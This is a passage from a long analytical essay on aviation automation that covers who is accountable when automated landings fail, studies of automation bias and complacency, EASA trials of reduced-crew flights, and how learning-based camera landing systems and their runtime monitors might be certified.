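The Air Current's reporter wrote that if the King Air had crashed, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information they needed to supervise the system. Dietrich, the certification consultant, distinguished for her between responsibility, which means having to perform a task, and accountability, which means having to answer for the outcome. Engineers can give responsibility to a machine, but Dietrich holds that only a person, or an organisation made up of people, can be accountable. Over Colorado, the software chose the airport, flew the approach and worked the brakes, but the captain remained accountable for the flight.

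Engineers can therefore transfer nearly all of a pilot's tasks to a machine without changing who is accountable. Reliable Robotics plans eventually to move the pilot to the ground but keep that person accountable for the flight's safety, because the aviation system already works this way. Brandon Suarez, a vice president of the company, said that its engineers ask what information or capability a person must have to be held accountable. This is a good test, and a pilot whose manual does not say that the aircraft cannot go around lacks some of that information.

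In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

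The Zurich controller is a painful example, although he did make mistakes. He was working alone that night at two screens ten feet apart while his colleague rested. His employer, Skyguide, accepted this as normal when traffic was light. Maintenance work had shut down the main telephone line and the display that would have warned him of the conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his screen and tried three times to call him, but could not get through. The BFU concluded that the Zurich controller could not do all his tasks safely.

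Skyguide also had a warning in May 2001, when the same controller let two aircraft come too close together. Swiss investigators noted that he had no second controller to back him up. The company held a 30-minute meeting with him and added a distance scale to its radar screens. In 2004, before the BFU published its findings, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller.

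The organisations eventually answered for their part. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU criticised Skyguide more widely than any other party, and the company accepted that it had not been running its training and safety management properly. In the Swiss Federal Council's *Investigation Report on the Überlingen aircraft accident* (2004), the government accepted that people in Switzerland had made some of the errors and announced that the Swiss president had apologised to Russia's president.

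News coverage can blame the person closest to an incident even after investigators have identified other causes. AVweb's *Autoland Runway Excursion Blamed On Pilots* blamed the Singapore Airlines crew for the Munich incident. The BFU, whose investigations are not meant to assign blame, did list the crew's decision to land automatically as an immediate cause. But it also called the decision understandable, and it attributed the incident partly to the airline's manual, which recommended automatic landings without requiring crews to consider whether the beam was protected.

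Elish's idea fits other cases less well. The Turkish Airlines pilots missed something they could see and had a clear duty to watch, so criticising them was not simply a way to protect Boeing. The Dutch Safety Board also directed four of its eleven recommendations at Boeing, two at the airline, and most of the rest at regulators and air traffic control. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing took most of the blame. In 2021, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

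People should therefore guard against the moral crumple zone without assuming that every operator who gets blamed is a scapegoat. It would be fairer to hold each party accountable for what it knew and could have changed. In Munich, the crew should answer for not telling the controller about the automatic landing, and the airline for a manual that made this step easy to overlook. If the Colorado landing had gone wrong, the pilots should have answered for leaving the system on once they were fit to fly, and Garmin for the false radio message and for not telling pilots that the system could not go around.

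Dividing accountability like this lets each party blame the others. A captain who answers for the whole flight has a strong reason to check everything, including the work of people who aren't on board. Airlines and regulators can preserve that incentive by keeping the captain accountable for the flight while also holding manufacturers and managers accountable for problems only they could have fixed.

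## Whether people can supervise a reliable machine

Accountability gives a captain a motive to watch an automatic landing closely, but the motive does not help if people cannot supervise a machine that hardly ever fails. Bainbridge thought they could not. Psychologists have tested the claim since the early 1990s, first on students using simple simulators and later on airline pilots.

### Failures that people miss

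In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 24 people who were not pilots do three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a marker on target by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to correct any fault the system missed. For half of them, the system's reliability stayed constant, and for the rest it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught about 33 percent of the faults the system missed, while those with changing reliability caught 82 percent.

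Even at its best, the steady automation corrected only seven faults in eight, and no authority would certify an autoland that unreliable. People still came to rely on it within about 20 minutes. But in another experiment, participants who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. This is encouraging for landings, because a well-prepared crew has few other jobs in the last few miles. A crew still working through its checklist, like the one on Turkish Airlines flight 1951, is more like the participants who had three jobs.

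Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Somebody with three jobs has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to look less often at a gauge that rarely requires action. To prove complacency, an experimenter would have to show that people looked less often than the best possible strategy required. This is a fair criticism of the word "complacency", but the failures still went uncorrected. It also suggests that telling pilots to be less complacent will do little if they are already dividing their attention sensibly.

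In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also had 80 students fly a simple simulator, half of them with a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed a response. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer sometimes wasn't. When the computer gave no alert for an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those who had only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time. These figures cover only the occasions when the computer was wrong, so they do not show that people would be better off without one.

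Airline pilots also made these errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe an experiment with 25 pilots who each flew a simplified airliner simulator alone. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the automation failures that triggered no alarm, such as a new altitude that did not load correctly into the autopilot. The simulator also displayed a false engine fire message while the other engine readings stayed normal. Every pilot who saw the message shut the engine down, although pilots said in a questionnaire that a message alone would not be enough reason to.

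Shutting down a healthy engine can be defended as caution, because an airliner can fly without it and ignoring a real fire could be fatal. But about two-thirds of the pilots also remembered at least one other sign of fire, though there were no others, and that is harder to defend. Investigators should therefore be careful with what a crew remembers having checked.

A second pilot may not catch such mistakes, because two people who read the same display can easily believe the same false message. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested crews of two airline pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) and found that they were still prone to these mistakes, much as pilots on their own had been.

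### Skills that fade, and skills that last

A pilot who does notice a fault then has to fly the aircraft. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised. But without the automation, many struggled to keep track of where they were, work out what to do next, or recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more when the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

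Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to decline, so the experiment supports her only in part. It suggests that during an automatic landing, pilots are more likely to have trouble recognising a problem than landing the plane by hand afterwards. But the experiment tested only sixteen pilots, all of whom had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, and Bainbridge was most worried about their successors.

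Newer evidence of fading skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Before the software arrived, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. Still, spotting a small growth on a screen requires attention, like the tasks the 747 pilots found hard.

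### EASA's study of reduced crews

EASA hired the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to find out whether the reduced crews that IFALPA opposes could be as safe as two pilots. The researchers used simulators to test flights on which one pilot sleeps during the cruise. They studied single-pilot airliners only through published research and experience from smaller aircraft.

Neither simulator trial continued to a landing, but both tested a plan that would leave one pilot alone in the cruise for up to two and a half hours, with little to do except supervise an autopilot. Crews may already take turns to nap in their seats, but for no more than 45 minutes.

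Nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, 2025). Each crew flew two flights, and the captain left the cockpit during both. On the flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill off Portugal. The cabin crew's reports on the passenger's condition got worse, then better, then much worse, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land. Four of the nine pilots left alone in the cockpit called the captain back after one of the first two reports. The other five waited until a doctor on board wanted to land as soon as possible.

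One of those who waited headed for Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. He discovered the mistake when he reviewed the decision with the captain. Catching such mistakes is the purpose of having a second pilot. But in another crew, the captain himself chose Lisbon after coming back, because he had missed the closure notice.

On the other flight, from Munich to San Francisco, the aircraft lost one hydraulic system, and then a second as the captain sat down again. The lone pilots rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 when the passenger was ill. Individual ratings ranged from 0 to 10, so the median is a poor guide to how a particular pilot would cope. All nine pilots called the captain within a few minutes, because the warning was on their list of reasons to call. They had no clear rule for the sick passenger, and the timing of their calls varied much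 more.

Alarms signaled both hydraulic failures, and the aircraft displayed the steps for dealing with them. The trial therefore tested whether one person could cope with a known fault, and it provides very little evidence about whether that person would notice a fault that set off no alarm. It also included no flights on which both pilots stayed in the cockpit, so nobody can tell how much of the workload came from being alone.

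People think less clearly just after waking, an effect called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. The captains were therefore supposed to only watch and be briefed for the first 15 minutes after their return. On 11 of the 18 flights, the captain started working sooner. These captains had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar and had not slept, so they had less reason to obey than a groggy captain would. But people are poor judges of their own sleep inertia, and a captain who has just woken to a double hydraulic failure will probably not want to wait either. While the captain recovers, the other pilot has to either wait or decide alone. On eight flights the lone pilot started to divert without the captain, and four of those crews later changed their destination.

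*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial in which pilots did sleep, run in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly twice each, but could recruit only five, who flew once. For three crews, an airport closure cut the sleeping pilot's rest short after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and faced the fire 40 minutes after it ended.

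The crews with a newly woken pilot took an average of 1.2 minutes to discharge the first fire extinguisher, and the others took 1.0 minute. With so few crews, that difference is not meaningful. In one of the three crews with a woken pilot, however, that pilot did not feel fit to act, and the captain had to do both jobs. The captain managed it, but comparing only the times would not have shown that the crew had lost its second pilot.

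Four of the five pilots who stayed awake reported high fatigue while alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Those who flew the full period also became very bored. They had arrived at three in the morning after a short night, and the researchers did not let them have coffee or food, so the results are probably worse than they would be on many real flights. Again, the study had no comparison crew with both pilots awake. EASA's review of earlier research found too little evidence to say how monotony and boredom affect reduced crews.

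### What a second pilot adds

A second pilot can also take over if the first one falls ill. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths were on aircraft with a single pilot. This is strong evidence for having something aboard that can take over, but it does not show that a person has to fill that role, because none of those aircraft had emergency autoland.

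Pilots rarely collapse completely, but they are quite often not at their best. In a survey for the project, pilots reported noticing a subtle incapacity in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. That figure seems to include severe tiredness, but it leaves out the cases they failed to notice. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to realise that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and some took four minutes. An aircraft on final approach descends more than 1,000 feet in 90 seconds. Even so, the researchers found no device that could match a human colleague, who can see that someone is sweating or making no sense and ask what is wrong.

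Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that nobody can currently show that smaller crews are as safe as larger ones, and IFALPA cites this conclusion against smaller crews. The researchers' main concerns were detecting incapacity, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking, for which they found no adequate substitute. The lone pilot also cannot leave the seat for two and a half hours, while healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask.

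The conclusion is the researchers' own and does not bind EASA, though according to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association took it to mean that single-pilot airliners had stalled for now. The researchers could not judge whether the systems meant to make up for the absent pilot work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. The study does not rule out a future aircraft with a good enough incapacity detector and an automatic cross-check.

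The study also does not establish that two pilots monitor automation well. It takes today's two-pilot crew as the standard because airlines already fly safely that way. Mosier's experiments suggest that having two people watch the same screen contributes less to this safety record than one might suppose. Having a spare pilot probably matters more, as does having someone to talk a decision through with, which is how the A350 crew found its mistake about Lisbon.

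### People checking AI advice

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 similar experiments with artificial intelligence, published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, the AI system gave advice and a person made the final decision. On average, people did better with AI than without it. But the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, a small but real loss. The AI system's advice improved people's results on tasks they already did better than the system, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the system was better.

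The AI systems in those experiments are now old, so the average is no guide to how today's systems would do. The pattern may still hold for newer systems. If it does, a person who checks an AI's advice becomes more likely to make the final decision worse as the AI improves. However, the experiments mostly measured average accuracy on tasks where no single mistake was a disaster. A supervisor who spoils a few good decisions might still be worth having if they prevent one fatal crash, and average accuracy cannot show whether they would.

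*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how people handle bad advice. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others. All the doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, and their training had covered how to evaluate them.

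The trial shows that errors in the AI systems' advice made it into the doctors' diagnoses. It does not show that doctors would do better without the advice, because every doctor had an AI system to consult. A doctor reading a case has minutes to think and can look things up. If people miss errors in those conditions, it would be unwise to expect a pilot with eight seconds to catch many.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

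An airline could apply the 1993 finding about variable reliability only by making its autoland worse. Giving people some of the work back is more practical. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), participants who looked after the gauges themselves for ten minutes in the middle of a session caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. For pilots, the nearest equivalent is to fly some approaches by hand in good weather. The experiment measured the benefit over minutes, so it doesn't show that the benefit would last from one month to the next.

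Deliberate test failures also help somewhat. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Some saw the computer make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen the errors later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

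Part of the reason may be that people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for a target in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Partly for this reason, airport security software already inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. Unlike a screener, who can stop the belt and find out that the gun was a test, a landing crew cannot pause the landing to check whether a fault is real.

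Merely warning people seems to do very little. In their experiment with two-pilot crews, Mosier and Skitka's team also trained pilots about automation bias and displayed prompts to check what the automation had done, but neither had any effect.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, although designers often hope explanations will help people spot bad recommendations. Vaccaro's team pooled experiments and did not find that explanations or displayed confidence made a reliable difference.

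Showing pilots a computer's confidence in its advice did help them in one well-designed trial. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, had 30 flying instructors make simulated approaches in icing conditions while a computer advised them where ice was forming. Half knew only how reliable the computer was overall. The others could see its confidence at each moment, and they stalled less often and were more willing to change their response when the first one did not work.

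Showing the system's confidence could be useful in an autoland display, but only for problems that the system can detect. At Munich, all three receivers agreed, so a display that accurately reported the system's confidence would have shown the crew a high number as the aircraft drifted towards the grass. A useful display would need a source of information that does not depend on the beam, such as a satellite position or a camera.

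### What would settle the question for landings

None of these experiments measured how often airline crews miss a silent fault during an automatic landing. To find out, researchers would need to put qualified crews in a full simulator, give them many uneventful landings, and then introduce a fault like the one at Munich. They should test both one-pilot and two-pilot crews, and record how many faults each crew missed, how long it took to act, whether its action worked, and how often it disconnected a healthy system.

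In a test of how well pilots supervise a reliable machine, the fault must come as a surprise. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, found that 18 Boeing 747 pilots coped well with stalls, wind shear and engine failures when these came as they did in training, but much less consistently when they came unexpectedly. Each crew can therefore give only one or two valid results before it starts looking for the next fault.

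The trial therefore needs many crews. If nine crews, as many as flew the A350, each faced one silent fault and all nine caught it, crews in general could still miss as many as 28 percent of such faults, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The number of crews needed depends on how much the designer wants to rely on them. The table gives the number that would have to catch the fault without a single miss, assuming that every missed fault is fatal and that the target is the British one of a single fatal accident in ten million landings.

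| How often the system has a silent fault | Share of faults the crew may miss | Crews needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000,000 landings | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| Once in 100,000 landings | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Once in 10,000 landings | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A trial is affordable with 29 crews but not with 2,995. It is also doubtful that crews would pass the harder tests, since even the students with no automated aid to rely on missed three events in 100. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably claim that pilots will catch most of the silent faults in a system that is already very good, but it could not support a claim that pilots make up for a system with frequent silent faults.

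Airlines could add evidence from real flights. Norden reported five unsuccessful approaches in 725, and at that rate it would take about 43,500 automatic landings to collect 300 cases. The Trident fleet alone had made more landings than that by 1980. Researchers would have to find the cases in the flight recorders, because crews cannot report faults they never noticed. They would still need the simulator for silent faults in fog, because many of the real cases would be easier ones, with an alarm or a clear view of the runway.

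## Whether the case for automatic landing carries over to learning systems

The number of crews needed for such a trial depends on how often the landing system has a silent fault. Engineers can estimate this for today's autoland because they wrote the rules it follows and know how its parts fail. A learning system gets its behaviour from data instead. To build one that recognises runways, engineers take a neural network, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and show it thousands of labelled photographs. A training program adjusts the numbers until the network marks the runway correctly in nearly all the photographs, without anyone writing down how it does so.

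Autoland could be certified for several reasons. Its task is narrow: it only has to land on a runway that the crew has chosen. Engineers wrote its control laws, the formulas that turn a deviation from the beam into a movement of the controls, and they knew how its components could fail. Airports prepared the runways by installing antennas and keeping traffic away from them. Success is also easy to measure by checking whether the wheels touch down within the permitted 763 metres.

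A learning system built for landing still has a narrow task and a measurable result. A test pilot can record where the wheels touched down without knowing how the system found the runway. Engineers can also keep most of the written control laws if they use a neural network only to find the runway and let an ordinary autopilot fly the aircraft.

Learning systems have no written rules for recognising a runway, so engineers cannot list many of the ways they might fail. A network can run on perfectly healthy hardware and still mark a taxiway as the runway when the sun is low. An analysis of what happens when each part breaks will not find this error, because no part has broken. A regulator cannot simply insist on written rules either. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, argues that engineers use machine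 learning mainly because they cannot express the behaviour they want in explainable logic.

The case for a prepared runway carries over only partly to landing by camera. A camera's main attraction is that it needs no radio beam, which many airports lack. But while an airport can keep vehicles away from an antenna, it has little control over how snow, glare or worn paint changes the look of its runway.

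Some companies avoid the problem by not using machine learning to fly the aircraft. Jonathan Lovegren of Wisk, which is developing air taxis with no pilot aboard, told the magazine FLYING that the company's system follows fixed rules, much like a Boeing 737 on autopilot. Luuk van Dijk, the founder of Daedalean, preferred statistical methods because they can deal with an uncertain environment. Rules are the safer choice when something else supplies the aircraft's position. They are much less useful for interpreting camera images, which was not feasible before modern neural networks, according to EASA (2020).

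### Thirty million landings

If engineers cannot explain how a system works, they could try to prove its safety by testing it. Let *p* be the chance of a fatal failure in one landing. The chance that *n* landings all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a manufacturer needs so many landings without a failure that a system failing at that rate would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through them:

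(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

The British target of one in ten million therefore requires about 30 million landings. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each landing five times a day, would take more than 16 years to make them. A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires about three billion hours of flight. If each aircraft flies 50,000 hours in its working life, it would take 60 such fleets to fly that many hours.

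Even these numbers assume no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47 million landings. A system that only just met the target would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. To have a three-in-four chance, it would have to be ten times better than the target.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, calculated how long engineers would have to test a system before seeing it fail, if it is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. The average wait would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

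They also examined two shortcuts. One is to correct each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of a wrong answer fell from 98 percent after the first correction to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

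The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, like the channels of an autopilot. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their mistakes had been independent. Networks trained on the same photographs could easily make the same mistakes too.

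All of those programs were written by hand, so testing cannot prove that ordinary flight software is safe enough either. Authorities accept such software because they also have evidence about its design. An engineer can trace the requirement to begin the flare at 50 feet to a particular piece of code, have a colleague review it and test every path through it. These steps do not produce a measured failure rate. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". It would therefore be unfair to demand that learning systems have a statistical proof that no other flight software has, but their developers do need something to replace the tracing and review.

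Simulation can supply part of the evidence. Thirty million approaches of four minutes each add up to two million hours, and 1,000 computers working in parallel could simulate them in less than three months. For ordinary autoland, the simulator has to reproduce the wind, the beam and the aircraft, but for a camera it must also reproduce everything that affects the picture, including wet tarmac, low sun and insects on the lens. Thirty million perfect landings in simulation are no evidence that the system can cope with a condition the programmers left out.

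Test results also apply only to the version of the software that was tested. An engineer who changes the height of the flare in ordinary code can usually show which other functions the change doesn't affect. Retraining a network on pictures of snowy runways may alter all its weights, and it could then perform worse on dry ones. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, lists sensitivity to such updates among the problems that set AI apart from conventional software. Unless the manufacturer can show which old results still hold, it has to build its test record again from zero. A company with a long record of safe landings would then have a reason not to fix a known weakness.

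### Finding the runway with a camera

A camera-based landing system typically starts by roughly locating the runway in the image. A network then marks points on the runway, such as its four corners. The system calculates the camera's position from where these points appear in the image and the runway's real dimensions. It combines this position with those from other sensors, and the autopilot follows the result as it would follow a radio beam.

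Small errors in the image can become large errors in position. In an image with 100 pixels per degree, a runway 45 metres wide is about 46 pixels across from three nautical miles away. If the system places the whole runway one pixel too far to the left, the estimated position shifts by only about a metre. But if it calculates distance from the runway's width alone, a one-pixel error in the width changes the estimated distance by about 120 metres.

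An ordinary camera also captures roughly what a pilot sees. It could bring automatic landing to many more runways in reasonable weather, but it cannot replace the radio beam in fog that cuts visibility to 75 metres.

Airbus tested the idea on a large airliner, an A350, in a project called ATTOL that ended in 2020. The company reported more than 500 test flights. About 450 of them collected video for developing the software, and six tested the automatic flying, with five take-offs and landings on each. The trials showed that a camera can guide an airliner through a take-off and a landing, but 30 landings are too few to show how reliably it does so. Even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of almost one in ten.

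Researchers have since worked mainly on making the network estimate how large its error may be. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains why the aircraft needs this estimate. The system gives more weight to sensors with smaller stated errors, so a camera whose error is understated can outweigh a more accurate sensor. For example, the camera might put the aircraft ten metres left of the centreline while a satellite receiver with a typical error of three metres puts it exactly on the line. If the network estimates its error at one metre, the combined position is nine metres left. If it estimates ten metres, the combined position is less than one metre left.

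The paper's error estimates matched the real errors much better on landing images than on more varied scenes. The paper attributes this to the limited range of views during a landing, which is a reason to give learning systems narrow tasks. But a set of images with little variety may leave out the conditions most likely to cause trouble.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports a network that located runway points more accurately than the designs it was compared with and gave well-calibrated error estimates of less than a pixel. The paper also adapts a check from satellite navigation. Four corners are more than the system needs to calculate a position, so it can compare where each corner should appear from that position with where the network put it. If the two differ by too much, the system rejects the result. This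 should catch one misplaced corner, but not a network that had marked all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, because those corners would also fit a single position.

Another method adds a safety margin to the network's output. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to the box that a network draws around the runway, because an error there affects every later step. Engineers run the network on images not used in training, measure how far its boxes miss, and choose a margin large enough to cover, say, 95 percent of the misses. The same margin will then cover about 95 percent of new images, provided that they come from the same range of conditions. The first images of a snow-covered runway may fall outside that range. To guarantee a miss rate of one in ten million, engineers would also need at least ten million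 independent images, so the method does not solve the testing problem.

Readers often cannot tell which conditions a published system has been shown to handle. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a set of runway images for comparing such systems, notes that earlier work has shown landing by camera alone to be technically feasible, but that most of these studies use private data or images from a single simulator and that they rarely describe the operating domain in detail. A high accuracy score is of little use to a captain who does not know whether the test images included dusk, rain or a runway like the one ahead.

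Formal verification proves something about every input in a defined set instead of testing a sample. *LARD 2.0* reports that researchers have obtained such guarantees for networks that find runway points. A proof might establish that no small change in brightness can move a predicted corner by more than two pixels. But snow alters a runway's appearance far more than a small change in brightness does, and nobody has a formula for every picture that a snowy runway could produce. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) takes a more promising approach, building the position estimate on a geometric model of how an object appears to a camera. This suits runway markings, which have known shapes, but the proof still depends on the model being accurate.

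### What EASA and the FAA have proposed

EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. In the table, the levels are EASA's and the landing examples are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI system does | Possible use in landing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Sorting recorded approaches after the flight |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand a situation or decide | Outlining the runway on a display while the pilot lands by hand |
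| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Landing by camera while the crew watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Landing by camera when nobody aboard can fly |

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposed rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems trained on a fixed body of data. They leave out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

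EASA's approach replaces some of the missing design evidence with evidence about the training. Its conference paper states that nobody can separate a network's behaviour from the data and the learning process that produced it. The maker of a camera-based landing system would therefore have to explain how it chose and labelled its runway images, show that they represent the declared operating domain, and test the network on runways it had not seen. It would also have to watch for declining performance in service. This approach is sensible and provides much better evidence than a single accuracy score. The evidence is still weaker than tracing a requirement through code, because no one has yet established how much good training data reduces the chance of a rare, fatal error.

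The proposal also relies on human oversight for Level 2, although the experiments on monitoring give little reason to expect a crew to catch every silent error. EASA seems aware of this, since its paper says that having a human in the loop is not enough and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic.

None of this was binding by the autumn of 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A later proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that extends to Level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August. In the meantime, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept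 paper* mentions several certification projects under way, including one for an AI system that detects other aircraft.

The US is at an earlier stage. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, identifies the same difficulty, that these systems gain their abilities by learning rather than by design. JDA Solutions' *Does EASA's AI Initiative require immediate FAA Response?*, a consultancy's commentary, summarises the roadmap's plan to start with low-risk uses and expand gradually. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and needs continuous monitoring. A landing system that kept learning would be very hard to certify, because it might have changed since engineers tested it.

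The FAA's document is a plan, not a regulation, and the agency does not appear to have followed it with detailed requirements like EASA's. The plan was also aligned with a presidential order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The lawyers Emanuilov and Dheu (2021) argue in *Flying High for AI?* that regulators are asking the wrong question, because trustworthiness belongs to the institutions that approve an AI system and not to the system itself. They have a point, since passengers cannot inspect a neural network and have to rely on whoever did. The 737 MAX accidents damaged trust in the FAA as well as in the aircraft. But good institutions are not sufficient, because an honest and competent authority can still lack a reliable way to assess a new technology.

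### Monitors and simple backups

Optimists reply that engineers can surround the network with ordinary software that they know how to certify, instead of proving that the network itself is safe. A runtime monitor checks the network's output in flight and switches to a simple backup controller if the output breaks a written limit. For a landing, the backup could be a conventional autopilot that climbs away.

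If the network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 landings and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, only one landing in ten million goes wrong. Supporting the figure for the network takes about 30,000 landings without an error, but supporting the figure for the monitor takes about 3,000 errors, all of them caught. At one error in 10,000 landings, engineers would need 30 million landings to collect that many errors, and the monitor was supposed to make that many landings unnecessary. They can provoke errors in a simulator instead, but then they have to assume that these resemble the ones that will occur in service.

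The optimists' argument is stronger if the monitor's reliability comes from its design. A monitor that compares the camera-based position with a satellite position is simple enough for engineers to analyse in full. Like Howard's comparator, it can catch an error whose cause no one foresaw. The satellite position can be too inaccurate for landing and still show that the aircraft is lined up with the wrong runway. Alves and colleagues recommend placing monitors throughout a system to catch errors before they reach the controls.

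Sceptics can point out that a monitor checks only the limits that somebody thought to write, so one that compares positions will not detect a truck on the runway. The backup also needs time to work. An aircraft can easily climb away at 500 feet, but in Munich the automatic go-around stopped working as the wheels touched the ground. A very sensitive monitor would break off good landings, perhaps when the aircraft is short of fuel. The European Cockpit Association goes further and, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for such uses.

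That would be too strict if it ruled out using the network itself as the monitor. In Munich, where visibility was two kilometres, a camera could have shown the drift that the receivers missed. If conventional autoland flies the aircraft and the camera only checks it, an error the camera misses leaves the crew no worse off than today, as long as having the camera does not make them less alert. A false alarm causes a go-around. This would be a good first use of a learning system in landing, because it could add to safety long before anyone could show that the system was fit to land the aircraft.

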